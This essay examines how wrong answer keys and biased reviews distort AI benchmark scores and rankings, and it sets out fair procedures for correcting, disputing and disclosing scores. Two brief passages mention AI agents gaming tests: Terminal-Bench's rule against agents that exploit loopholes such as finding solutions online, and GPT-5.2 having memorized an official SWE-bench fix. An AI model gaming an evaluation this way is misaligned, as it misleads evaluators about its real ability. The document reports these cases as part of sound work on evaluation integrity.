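The corrections leave the order of the models unchanged, except that they break a tie between Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max. The tie itself may be a copying error, because the two models have identical original scores in both columns, while the paper's text gives Qwen3-Max a gain of 8.92 points, which would put its original score at 29.3%.

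The corrections changed the gaps between models more than their order. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9, and Qwen3-Max's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 5.1 to 1.8. On the changed items alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first.

The corrections also made the models look less overconfident. Zhai and colleagues measured calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. On the changed items, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28. When an answer key is wrong, a model that is confident and right is scored as confidently wrong, so bad keys distort calibration error as well as accuracy.

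### How much of the gain is real?

The models' own answers influenced the corrections, so some of the gain could be circular. In the first stage, an item that strong models consistently failed could get an extra review. In the second, a model that proposed corrections could see other models' earlier responses. If reviewers sometimes accepted a model's plausible but wrong answer, scores would rise without justification. A wrong key that the models happened to match would attract less suspicion, and correcting it would have lowered scores.

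Zhai and colleagues took precautions against this. They did not treat agreement between models as proof, left the final decisions to human experts, and instructed the models to give no answer rather than guess. But the experts were not blinded to the models' answers, so anchoring remains possible.

In the published scores, five of the seven models have a gain on all items that is almost exactly 26% of their gain on the corrected items. This suggests that about 26% of the items had a new question or key, and that the rest, including the undecided ones, stayed in the test unchanged. If so, Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly 48% on the unchanged items, close to its 49% on the corrected ones. But GPT-5.2 scored roughly 40% on the unchanged items and 52% on the corrected ones, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored roughly 24% and 43%.

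Most models therefore scored much higher on the corrected items than on the unchanged ones. This would happen if the corrections had shifted the answer keys towards the models' answers. It would also happen because the benchmark's makers originally kept questions that models failed. That filter let in easy questions with wrong keys as well as hard questions with right ones, and models can get the easy questions right once the keys are corrected. To tell these explanations apart, specialists who have not seen any model's answer could solve a random sample of the changed items. If they usually reached the new key, the gain would be mostly real.

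One published correction shows how hard these judgments can be. The item concerns speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model proposes text and a larger "target" model accepts or rejects it. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both parts. The original answer was less than 1, because graphics chips perform the two calculations slightly differently. The corrected answer is exactly 1, which is right for the algorithm in theory. But if the question's writer wanted to test knowledge of real hardware, the correction gives credit for the textbook answer that the question was designed to mark wrong.

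Models also became more confident after reviewers repaired faulty questions. On items with errors in the wording, their average confidence rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points, while it hardly changed across the full set. This suggests the new wording was clearer, although making the questions easier would have the same effect.

Alibaba's reviewers showed little sign of favouring their own company's model. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points (8.9 according to the text), less than the average gain of 9.0. However, this comparison can't detect a bias that helps all models equally.

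The corrections were probably right to raise scores, but they may have raised them too far. They changed 26% of the items, well above the 15.4% disagreement rate that the benchmark's makers reported. If only 15.4% of items needed a change and each change helped as much as it did here, the average gain would be about 5 points instead of 9.

An earlier clean-up had much less effect. Model scores stayed similar when Phan and colleagues finalised the benchmark in April 2025, after their bug bounty. This is consistent with the later result, because removing items barely raises the score of a model that fails nearly the whole benchmark. If a model scores 10% and the makers remove 5% of the items, all of which it had failed, its score rises to only 10.5%.

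### Why some rankings change and others don't

When reviewers correct some of a benchmark's items, the lead of model A over model B changes as follows:

change in lead = share of items changed × (A's gain on those items − B's gain on those items)

For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, this gives a change in Gemini's lead of 0.26 × (29.9 − 38.0) = −2.1 points, close to the actual change. To erase Gemini's 7.1-point lead, GPT-5.2 would have needed to gain 27 points more than Gemini on the changed items, but it gained only 8 more. The order held because the models were far apart, even though a quarter of the items had changed.

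Strong models score close to 100% on GSM8K, so their scores differ little. Truong and colleagues report that about 5% of its questions are invalid. If a revision changes 5% of items, a model that trails a rival by one point can catch up by gaining 20 points more than the rival on those items. If 20 models all score between 94% and 96%, a two-point gain can move one from last place to first. A change in rank as large as DeepSeek-R1's can therefore come from a small change in score.

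Correcting a faulty item leaves the ranking unchanged if the fault lowered every model's score equally. One GSM8K question asks how much four girls raised for a carnival. Kim raised $750, Alexandra $430, Maryam $700 and Sarah $300, which makes $2,180, but the answer key gives $2,280. Any model that adds correctly is marked wrong, so correcting the key raises the scores of all such models by the same amount.

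Other faults affect only some models. Another question describes a $20,000 car that "depreciates at a constant rate of 21% per year" and asks for its price after three years. The answer in the key is $7,400, which comes from subtracting $4,200 each year. A constant percentage rate usually means taking 21% off the remaining value each year, which gives about $9,861, but a model that answers this way is marked wrong. A weaker model that makes the same simplification as the key is marked right. Correcting the key would raise the first model's score and lower the second's.

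Faulty graders can affect models even more unevenly because models have consistent habits, such as writing out units. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a summary of research by Truong and colleagues, gives the example of a grader that accepted "$5" but rejected "5 dollars". Most of the invalid questions the researchers found when they checked 100 GSM8K items were invalid because of grading faults, so formatting is a plausible reason for DeepSeek-R1's low initial ranking.

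Corrections can also reverse the ranking when only two systems are compared. In the human review by Li and colleagues, JEV led GPT-6 on HaluEval by less than a point with the original labels, but GPT-6 had a small lead with the corrected ones. When two models are that close, a team should not call one better until someone has checked the items on which they differ.

### A human check that could hardly change the score

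Some studies report that human labels made almost no difference to a score. This result is evidence of the automated grader's accuracy only if the labels could have made a difference.

In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three models with web search to produce reference entries for 931 scientific papers. Each entry has up to nine graded fields, such as the author, year and page numbers. Fixed rules marked 93.6% of the 23,103 fields as correct or missing. An LLM judge sorted the other 1,472 into three kinds of error: partly correct, copied from a different paper, or invented.

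A person then relabelled a sample of 521 fields that the LLM judge had labelled, some of them from follow-up experiments. The person disagreed with the judge on 102 fields (Cohen's kappa 0.67). Yet replacing the judge's labels with the human ones changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

The design guaranteed this result, because accuracy counts only fields labelled correct and the person could choose only among the same three kinds of error. Changing "invented" to "partly correct", for example, still left the field counted as a fail. The sample was also small. Only 228 of its 521 fields came from the main experiment, about 1% of the fields in that experiment. The check measures how well the judge distinguishes one kind of error from another. To test the accuracy figure, the person would also have had to examine fields that the rules had settled and been free to label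 any field correct.

The rules themselves mattered much more. The main analysis passed an author field if the first author's last name was right. When Rao and Callison-Burch required the last names of all the authors, accuracy on that field fell by 11.1 points:

| Model | First author's last name | All authors' last names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.4% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5 | 93.1% | 82.3% |
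| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.6% | 76.6% |

Under the stricter rule, GPT-5 overtakes Gemini on this field, though their confidence intervals overlap. The stricter rule also wrongly rejects some entries. Of the 310 that lost their pass, 27% had the right names in a different format, for instance with the "Ó" in "Ó Séaghdha" in another position.

The overall ranking is better supported. Gemini scored 88.9%, GPT-5 81.4% and Claude 80.4%, and the order was the same when Rao and Callison-Burch counted only the fields settled by rules. So the LLM judge did not determine the ranking, but this comparison can't rule out errors in the rules.

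### Evidence from document retrieval

Researchers who study search engines met this problem decades earlier. To compare two search systems, they need people to judge which documents are relevant to a query. People disagree about relevance, so a different judge might have changed which system won.

Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether using different people's judgements changes how search systems rank. The data came from TREC, a series of workshops run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One person had originally judged the documents for each query. For one of the collections, Voorhees had two more people judge a sample of up to 200 relevant and 200 non-relevant documents per query. Choosing one of the three people's judgements separately for each query gives a huge number of possible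 answer keys. Voorhees scored the search systems against many of these keys and compared the resulting rankings.

The people often disagreed. When two of them judged the same documents, fewer than half of the documents that either called relevant were relevant to both. But the rankings were very similar. NIST gives the average Kendall correlation between them as 0.938. This statistic is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other:

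Kendall correlation = 1 − 2 × share of pairs in a different order

A value of 0.938 means that about 3% of pairs swapped order. With 20 systems, that would be about six of the 190 pairs.

The ranking was stable partly because each system's score is an average over many queries, which limits the effect of one person's unusual judgements. Another reason is that disagreements tend to involve borderline documents, which good and bad systems are about equally likely to return. The scores were less stable. According to slides from NIST, a system's absolute score changes when the assessor changes, but comparisons between systems almost always come out the same.

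This may not hold for every AI benchmark. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the experiment on a 2019 collection that researchers still use to test modern search systems. The collection has 43 short queries with no description of what the user wanted. Eight researchers supplied new judgements, two for each query, on a four-point scale.

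Agreement was even lower than in the earlier work, partly because the queries left so much open to interpretation. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one person imagined a reader whose sibling had cerebral palsy and who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined a medical reader who needed only the specific types, and marked nearly every document as not relevant. The overall ranking still changed little, with a Kendall correlation of 0.897, meaning about 5% of pairs switched order.

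But the changes were uneven. Keyword-based systems mostly kept their positions, while systems that used large language models, or had learned from them, moved much more. Some systems that used GPT-4o to reorder keyword search results fell significantly in rank. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against the same judgements have fitted some systems to the original assessors' opinions. A high correlation across all systems can therefore hide large changes in the few that readers care about most.

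### Correcting a score from an audit sample

HLE-Verified required experts to examine every item. If a team only wants to know what a model's score would be under human grading, it can estimate this from an audit sample:

corrected score = automated score + mean(human verdict − automated verdict)

A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. In the sample, each false rejection therefore contributes +1, each false acceptance contributes −1, and each item on which the person and the program agree contributes 0.

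Suppose the automated grader gives a model 73%. Reviewers check 200 randomly chosen verdicts and find 16 false rejections and 2 false acceptances. The mean difference between the human and automated verdicts is (16 − 2) / 200 = 0.07, so the corrected score is 73% + 7 points = 80%.

The standard error shows how much this estimate would vary from one random sample to another. It equals *s* / √*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences and *n* is the number of verdicts checked. Eighteen of the 200 differences are +1 or −1, so

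*s*² ≈ 18/200 − 0.07² = 0.0851

This makes *s* about 0.29 and the standard error about 2.1 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 76% to 84%.

The automated verdicts make the estimate more precise, even though some of them are wrong. If the team ignored them and reported only that people had passed 160 of the 200 responses, the score would still be 80%, but the standard error would be 2.8 points. The team would need about 375 human verdicts to match the precision of the combined method. A better grader would reduce the error further, to about 1 point if it made three false rejections and one false acceptance in 200.

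This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, a general statistical method that combines many machine predictions with a small number of human labels, using the labels to measure and remove the predictions' bias. It also works for other quantities, such as the difference between two groups or the slope of a trend. The resulting intervals are valid even if the machine is often wrong, although they become wider. If the grader is very poor, the corrected estimate can be less precise than one based on the human labels alone, and the automated verdicts should then get less weight.

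The method depends on sampling verdicts at random. In the example, about 54 of the 200 sampled verdicts would be fails. If reviewers looked only at fails, they would find that 16 of the 54, or 30%, were wrong. Applying that rate to all the fails would raise the score by 8 points to 81%, which is too high because the reviewers would have missed the false acceptances. The error is small here, but it would be large for a benchmark with weak tests.

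A team can still give more attention to fails if it samples passes and fails separately and weights the results correctly. Suppose it checks 120 random fails and 80 random passes, and finds the same error rates as before: 29.6% of fails and 1.4% of passes. The corrected score is then

73% + 27% × 0.296 − 73% × 0.014 = 80%

The standard error falls from 2.1 points to about 1.5 with the same number of reviews, because most of the uncertainty was about the fails.

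The formula also assumes that the human verdicts are correct. If reviewers are too lenient, they will find too many false rejections, and the standard error won't reflect this. A larger sample doesn't help, since it only gives a more precise estimate of what those reviewers think.

Ranking two models takes more reviews than correcting one score. If each model has its own audit of 200 verdicts like the one above, the standard error of the difference between them is about 2.9 points, so a difference of less than about 6 points could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 1,700 reviews per model. Checking both models' responses to the same items usually takes fewer reviews, because a faulty key often causes the same error in both scores, and these errors cancel out when the scores are compared.

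### Wrong keys as a ceiling

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong and a correct answer always fails on those items. A model that answers everything correctly would score 90%. The wrong keys have little effect on weak models' scores, because those models would have failed most of those items anyway. As models approach 90%, wrong keys account for a growing share of their remaining failures.

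This now matters for Humanity's Last Exam, on which Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. The table compares that score with Gemini 3 Pro's original 40.4%, assuming that 15.4% of the answer keys are wrong and that both models fail all of those items. The two models were tested under different conditions, so the table only illustrates the arithmetic.

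| | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 40.4% | 74.2% |
| Items failed | 59.6% | 25.8% |
| Share of those fails caused by wrong keys | 26% | 60% |
| Score on sound items only | 47.8% | 87.7% |

On these assumptions, most of Fable's failures would be due to flawed benchmark items. Its error rate on sound items would be 12.3%, less than half the 25.8% calculated from its reported score.

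A ceiling also makes progress look smaller than it is. If a later model scored 79%, the error rate on all items would fall from 25.8% to 21%, a reduction of about a fifth. On the sound items alone, it would fall from 12.3% to 6.6%, a reduction of nearly half. Someone who saw only the reported scores could wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

The exact ceiling is unknown. The 15.4% figure implies a ceiling of 84.6%. If all the corrections in HLE-Verified were right, about 26% of the text-only items had a faulty question or key, and a model that failed all of them could score at most 74%. But the seven models passed between 8% and 20% of those items in their original form, and allowing for a 20% pass rate raises the ceiling to about 79%. If either estimate is roughly right, Fable's score is somewhere between 5 and 10 points below the ceiling.

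Models can also score above the ceiling by guessing the keyed option on a multiple-choice item, remembering a published key, or making the same mistake as the person who wrote the question. Above the ceiling, a higher score may mean only that a model has become better at predicting the key's errors. It is little evidence that the model knows more chemistry or mathematics.

Parry and colleagues found a similar limit in document retrieval, where it comes from differences of opinion. They treated their annotators' judgements as a search system's output and scored them against the original judgements. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents are ranked first. The annotators' averaged judgements scored 0.81, while the best systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 would agree with the original assessors more closely than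 other informed people do, and may have learned those assessors' preferences.

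## Keeping comparisons between models fair

Suppose two models, A and B, each answer 800 of a benchmark's 1,000 items correctly. The automated grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. It therefore passes 720 right answers and 10 wrong ones from each model, so both score 73%. A's developer then reviews A's 270 fails, finds the 80 right answers the grader rejected, and overrides those grades. A's score rises to 81% while B's stays at 73%, so A now leads an equally good model by eight points, even though every override was correct.

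| Verdicts reviewed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| A's fails only | 81% | 73% |
| Both models' fails | 81% | 81% |
| All verdicts for both models | 80% | 80% |

### Rules for an even-handed review

Reviewers should check passes as well as fails. Checking only the fails leaves both models a point too high in this example, which doesn't affect the comparison because the grader makes the same errors for both. But suppose weak tests lead the grader to accept 20% of B's wrong answers instead of 5%. B then starts at 76%, and reviewing both models' fails raises it to 84%, against A's 81%. Reviewers would find the 40 wrong answers among B's passes only by checking those passes. A team that can't check all 2,000 verdicts can sample passes and fails at random for each model and correct both scores as described in the previous section.

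Reviewers also shouldn't know which model wrote a response. If 30 of each model's responses are borderline, a reviewer who hopes model A will win might pass 20 of A's and 10 of B's, enough for a one-point lead. Removing the model's name may not be enough, because other material can sway a grader. In *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge scored 100 pairs of identical answers, where one answer in each pair came with a record of the system checking its own claims. The judge gave both answers the same correctness score in 95 pairs and favoured the answer with the record in the other five.

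Each ruling should apply to every model's stored response to the item. Suppose 60 of the 80 false rejections that A's developer found came from wrong answer keys, and B had also answered 50 of those items correctly. Correcting the keys and re-grading B raises its score from 73% to 78%. Re-grading B makes the comparison fairer, but A still leads by three points because the search started with A's failures and nobody has looked for the faults that affected only B.

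The team should settle the rules, including which items count, before it knows which model they favor. Khoeurn and colleagues compared MARO, their system for answering questions about Korean policy reports, with a simpler system that retrieves passages and answers in one step. Ten of their 100 questions had no answer in the reports, and the simpler system correctly declined to answer all ten. On the other 90 questions, MARO led by 0.141 on the LLM judge's scale from 0 to 2, with a 95% interval from 0.015 to 0.274. On all 100, the lead was 0.060 and the interval included zero. Either choice of questions can be justified, so a team that saw both results first could pick the one it preferred.

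Quiz bowl, a team quiz popular in American schools and universities, has a similar rule. ACF, which publishes rules for the game, expects tournament directors to announce any rule changes in advance and apply them to every match.

### Re-grading and versions

Re-grading old responses works after a change to the answer key because the models' task hasn't changed, but a reworded question is a different task. Suppose model A answered 6 and model B answered 7 to "How many days are there between 3 March and 10 March?" The designers then change the question to "How many days after 3 March is 10 March?", with 7 as the only correct answer. Re-grading the old responses would fail A for how it interpreted the old wording. A might well answer 7 to the new question, but the only way to find out is to ask it. Models also need to be rerun after a change to the time limit or the tools they can use.

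Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands, needed new runs for this reason. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited version 2.0 with automated checks and an LLM judge, and found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists three kinds of fault: outside software that had changed since the benchmark's release, limits on time or computing resources that were too tight for valid solutions, and instructions that didn't match the tests. Fixing either of the first two changes the conditions in which an agent works, so it requires new runs. Fixing the third also requires them if the instructions change, but if the designers change only the tests, they can re-grade old work, provided they kept the files each agent produced.

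Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1 with a record of the changes to each task and a side-by-side comparison of scores on the old and new versions. The largest gain was 12.1 points, for Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.6. If that agent's results on the 61 unchanged tasks stayed the same, its pass rate on the repaired tasks rose by about 38 points. Some of that rise could be luck, because an agent doesn't solve exactly the same tasks every time.

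The order of 19 agents hardly changed. Buchanan and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.958 between the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order. But one agent could still have climbed six places. If it did, and the six agents it overtook each dropped one, the correlation would be 0.963.

Comparing one agent's score on version 2.0 with another's on version 2.1 could therefore produce a lead of up to 12 points that comes only from the change in version. Terminal-Bench has a separate leaderboard for version 2.1. Smaller changes need labels too, and one SWE-bench leaderboard uses version numbers to record changes to the setup in which models work.

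Rerunning a model costs money and may be impossible if its developer has withdrawn it. A team can instead compare models on the items that didn't change. In BioEVAL, Ye and colleagues finished their audit after running all 21 models. They withheld the two items that reviewers wanted to remove and the 19 that needed revision, then recalculated every score on the remaining 359 items. They plan to bring back the revised items in a later release.

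Withholding items treats every model alike, but the new scores aren't comparable with scores on the original 380 items. The withheld items included 16 that almost every model had failed and only five that every model had passed. The best model scored 90% on the shorter set. If it had failed all 16 hard items, its score on the full set would have been about 86%.

### Who may open a dispute

A model's developer is usually the first to notice an unfair fail. It has the model's full output and people who know how the model works, and it gains from every fail that is overturned. Excluding developers would leave many faults undiscovered. But if each developer reviews only its own model, scores will partly reflect how many people each company can spare. If A's developer finds all 80 of A's false rejections and B's developer, a small laboratory, finds ten of B's, A leads by 81% to 74%.

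Developers have an incentive to dispute their own model's failures, while rivals gain from finding passes it didn't earn. Letting anyone dispute any verdict makes use of both incentives. But some models will have nobody to argue for them, such as an old open-weight model whose developers no longer work on it. The organisers should check a random sample of those models' verdicts themselves.

### Protests in quiz competitions

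Quiz tournaments have dealt with disputed answers for decades. *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (Boyd-Graber and Börschinger, 2019) describes the procedure at major American competitions. Junior officials try to settle the dispute first, followed by the tournament director. If that fails, someone writes a summary that both sides must agree is accurate. Experts whom both sides accept then decide, without knowing which team is which.

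The agreed summary is easy to overlook. "The key is 1/2 and the response is 0.5" gives the expert only the facts, while a developer who writes "the response is mathematically equivalent to the key" is already arguing that the response is correct.

Contestants on American television quizzes also have advocates, assigned by an auditing company. One *Jeopardy!* contestant answered "endoscope" when asked for a fibre-optic instrument that surgeons use to look inside a patient, but the expected answer was a more specific term. The contestant's advocate asked for a review, and a panel of judges accepted "endoscope" as well. A benchmark could appoint an advocate for models whose developers aren't taking part.

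Under the rules of NAQT, a company that runs quiz bowl tournaments, only a team's coach or a player who was active at the time may protest, and they must do so before play moves on. The other team hears the reason for the protest. If the protest succeeds, officials add or remove points for either team as needed, so a team can also protest an answer that officials wrongly accepted. In games with several competitors, NAQT generally resolves protests about the same question together. NAQT's *Correctness Guidelines* give players, question writers and tournament directors the same written standard for what counts as correct.

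NAQT rules on a factual protest only if it could change who wins, so a team that lost by 50 points can't dispute a 10-point answer. Benchmark organisers can likewise start with the disputed items that separate closely ranked models, but they should review the others too, because people also use the scores to judge how capable a model is.

Boyd-Graber and Börschinger propose a similar system for question-answering benchmarks. All developers would submit their systems at the same time. The organisers would then reveal the questions and answers, hear protests, and calculate the scores only after settling them. The drawback is that they would need a new test set every year.

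To show the need for protests, Boyd-Graber and Börschinger examined two systems on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The newer one, XLNet-123, led the original XLNet by about four points. They checked 100 questions on which the newer system had won and judged about two-thirds of the wins spurious. In 56 cases the two answers were essentially the same, in seven the accepted set lacked a correct answer, and in five the question was bad. Because they sampled only the newer system's wins, and some of the older system's wins may also have been spurious, these results don't show that the true lead was a third as large.

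### Leaderboards with published rules

MLPerf and ARC Prize Verified both publish their procedures, and they handle conflicts of interest in opposite ways.

MLPerf measures how fast hardware and software can train or run AI models. Its disputes are about whether a company's entry followed the rules, not whether a model's answer was right, but the companies have the same incentives. Under MLPerf's 2024 rules, every company that submits results must review at least one other company's entry. An objection must cite the lines of code at fault and the rule they break. The two companies first try to resolve it themselves. If they can't, a committee that includes every submitter tries to reach a consensus, and if that fails, the submitters vote.

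Each company has one vote, even on objections to its own entry. MLPerf describes this as a "balance of interests", since the company's competitors vote too. Officials who haven't submitted anything vote only to break a tie. The committee can waive a fault that changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't affect the ranking, but the company must correct it in later entries.

Any member of MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf, can object to a result after it is published. A panel of at least four chairs screens the objection. If it has merit, an investigator with no conflict of interest writes a short report that includes the submitter's reply. This review process is still in use, and MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (2026) thanks the two people who led it for that round. The committee's discussions and votes are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it treats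 small and large companies alike.

The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit that makes ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games meant to test whether AI systems can adapt to unfamiliar tasks. Its *ARC Prize Verified* policy keeps competitors out of the evaluation process. The foundation runs the tests itself, and staff and board members with a financial or professional interest in a laboratory take no part in decisions about testing its models or publishing the results. The foundation accepts donations from AI laboratories, but it names its donors and doesn't let them delay results. Three outside academics review the methods, but not each score.

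If the foundation suspects someone of manipulating a result, it investigates and can remove the score, announce the removal and ban the developer. The policy includes no procedure for disputing an answer key or a single verdict, only an email address for feedback. A benchmark that needs such a procedure could combine the two approaches by letting rivals file objections and having people with no stake decide them.

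Terminal-Bench's rules focus on undeserved passes. Its *Leaderboard integrity update* requires entrants to supply a record of the agent's actions for every passing attempt. An attempt scores zero if the agent exploited a loophole, for instance by finding the solution online. Cheating by the entrant leads to immediate removal, and the organisers decide case by case whether to allow another entry. Honest mistakes are easier to fix. In September 2025, Terminal-Bench (2025) asked the developers of an agent called OB-1 for new results because it had run with the wrong time limits. OB-1 returned to first place after they reran it with the right ones.

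### What to disclose

A report of an adjudicated score should also give the automated score and the number of overrides in each direction. Anthropic did the first of these for the disputed airline tasks in τ²-bench. For the one-sided review at the start of this section, an honest table would look like this:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Automated score | 73% | 73% |
| Fails reviewed | 270 | 0 |
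| Fails changed to passes | 80 | 0 |
| Passes reviewed | 0 | 0 |
| Passes changed to fails | 0 | 0 |
| Adjudicated score | 81% | None |

The middle rows show that the reviewers examined only A's failed items, so the automated scores are the only fair comparison available. Without those rows, "81% against 73%" would make A look much better.

Readers also need to know:

- who the reviewers were, what qualified them, and whether they helped build the benchmark or have ties to a company whose model it tests
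- how often they agreed before any discussion, and on how many items
- which version of the benchmark the team used, with a log of each changed item, its old and new keys, and the reason for the change
- what rules the team set in advance, and where it departed from them

The report should also say if nobody outside the company has checked a score. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require companies to describe a result from an MLPerf benchmark as unverified if they didn't submit it for review.

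### Releasing results for every item

To check whether the reviewers were right, outsiders need item-level data (each question, each model's response and each verdict), not just summary figures. With this data, model B's developer could apply the rulings made by model A's developer to B.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluation can't be a proper science without such data, because an overall score can hide what a benchmark measures. Their example is a set of 1,000 simple deduction puzzles. In a typical puzzle, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model has to say what Emily is afraid of. When Jiang and colleagues grouped the items by which models passed them, the groups largely matched the animal in the answer. Some models may therefore have scored well partly because they tended to name certain animals, which nobody could have seen from the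 average score.

OpenEval is a public collection of item-level results that covers more than 225,000 items from 64 datasets and includes over 8 million scored responses.

The main objection to publishing test items is that developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a model trained on the answers will score too high. In 2023, Jacovi and colleagues proposed encrypting test data and restricting access to it. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy widens the gap between the organisations that hold the data and everyone else. They add that more researchers could detect training on test items if they could see the items and results.

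This answers only part of the objection, since detecting that a model has trained on an item doesn't make the item usable again. Adjudication records are also especially useful for learning the test, because they contain the correct answer and the reasons for it. The risk is real: OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had memorized details of an official fix in SWE-bench Verified.

Organisers can reduce the risk without keeping everything secret. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes models' outputs and scores for its public tasks and keeps other tasks private. Under Boyd-Graber and Börschinger's proposal, publication can't affect the current round, because every system has already answered. Organisers could also publish the table of passes and fails with the overrides marked, but leave out the questions and responses. Outsiders could then count the overrides for each model and calculate the statistics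 that Truong and colleagues use to find faulty items. They couldn't judge whether a particular override was correct, so an independent auditor would need access to the full records.

### Checking whether one reviewer decides the result

Even a blinded review of every response can depend on who the reviewers are. A simple test is to recalculate the result with each reviewer left out in turn. If leaving one out changes the conclusion, it depends partly on that person's judgement.

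Khoeurn and colleagues compared MARO with a simpler system by having six reviewers score pairs of answers from 0 to 2 for correctness, without knowing which system had written which. Five reviewers scored 28 pairs each, 18 from their own field and 10 that everyone scored. The sixth scored all 100. MARO's average score across the questions was 0.117 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.258.

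| Reviewer | Pairs scored | This reviewer's average difference | Result without this reviewer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | +0.143 | +0.120 | −0.027 to 0.269 |
| 2 | 28 | +0.179 | +0.117 | −0.029 to 0.265 |
| 3 | 28 | +0.179 | +0.102 | −0.033 to 0.241 |
| 4 | 28 | −0.429 | +0.167 | 0.035 to 0.303 |
| 5 | 28 | −0.214 | +0.154 | 0.010 to 0.300 |
| 6 | 100 | +0.140 | +0.040 | −0.128 to 0.206 |

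Four reviewers favoured MARO and two favoured the simpler system. With all six included, the interval contains zero, so the study doesn't establish that either system is more often correct. Leaving out reviewer 4 or reviewer 5 would have made MARO look reliably better. A team that wanted that result could have found a reason to exclude one of them, perhaps for being too harsh. Khoeurn and colleagues kept all six because they held that preferring one system isn't a reason to exclude a reviewer.

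Reviewer 6 has the most influence, with about 47% of the weight in the average, because ninety of the questions had only two reviewers and reviewer 6 was always one of them. Without reviewer 6, MARO's lead falls to 0.040. Spreading the second reviews among several people would have made the result less dependent on one person.

Some of the split probably reflects different standards, because pairs of reviewers gave the same score only 50.8% of the time when they judged the same answer. But the reviewers mostly scored different questions, so some of the split may also come from the subjects they covered. Reviewer 4 covered population policy, and the simpler system may have been better on that subject.

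A team can run the same check on pass-or-fail verdicts by leaving out each reviewer in turn, recounting the votes, and seeing whether the ranking changes. The check won't detect a bias that several reviewers share, since leaving out one of them would change little.

Khoeurn and colleagues also disclosed that they had reviewer 6 rescore the ten unanswerable questions partway through. Reviewer 6 had misunderstood the instructions and marked eight of the questions "cannot assess" for correctness, so the team clarified the instructions before the rescoring. With the original scores, leaving out those eight, MARO's lead was 0.142 and the interval just excluded zero (0.004 to 0.283). With the new scores, the lead was the 0.117 reported above. The change is less suspicious because it weakened the case for the team's own system, and publishing both results lets readers see how much depended on ten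 questions and one reviewer.
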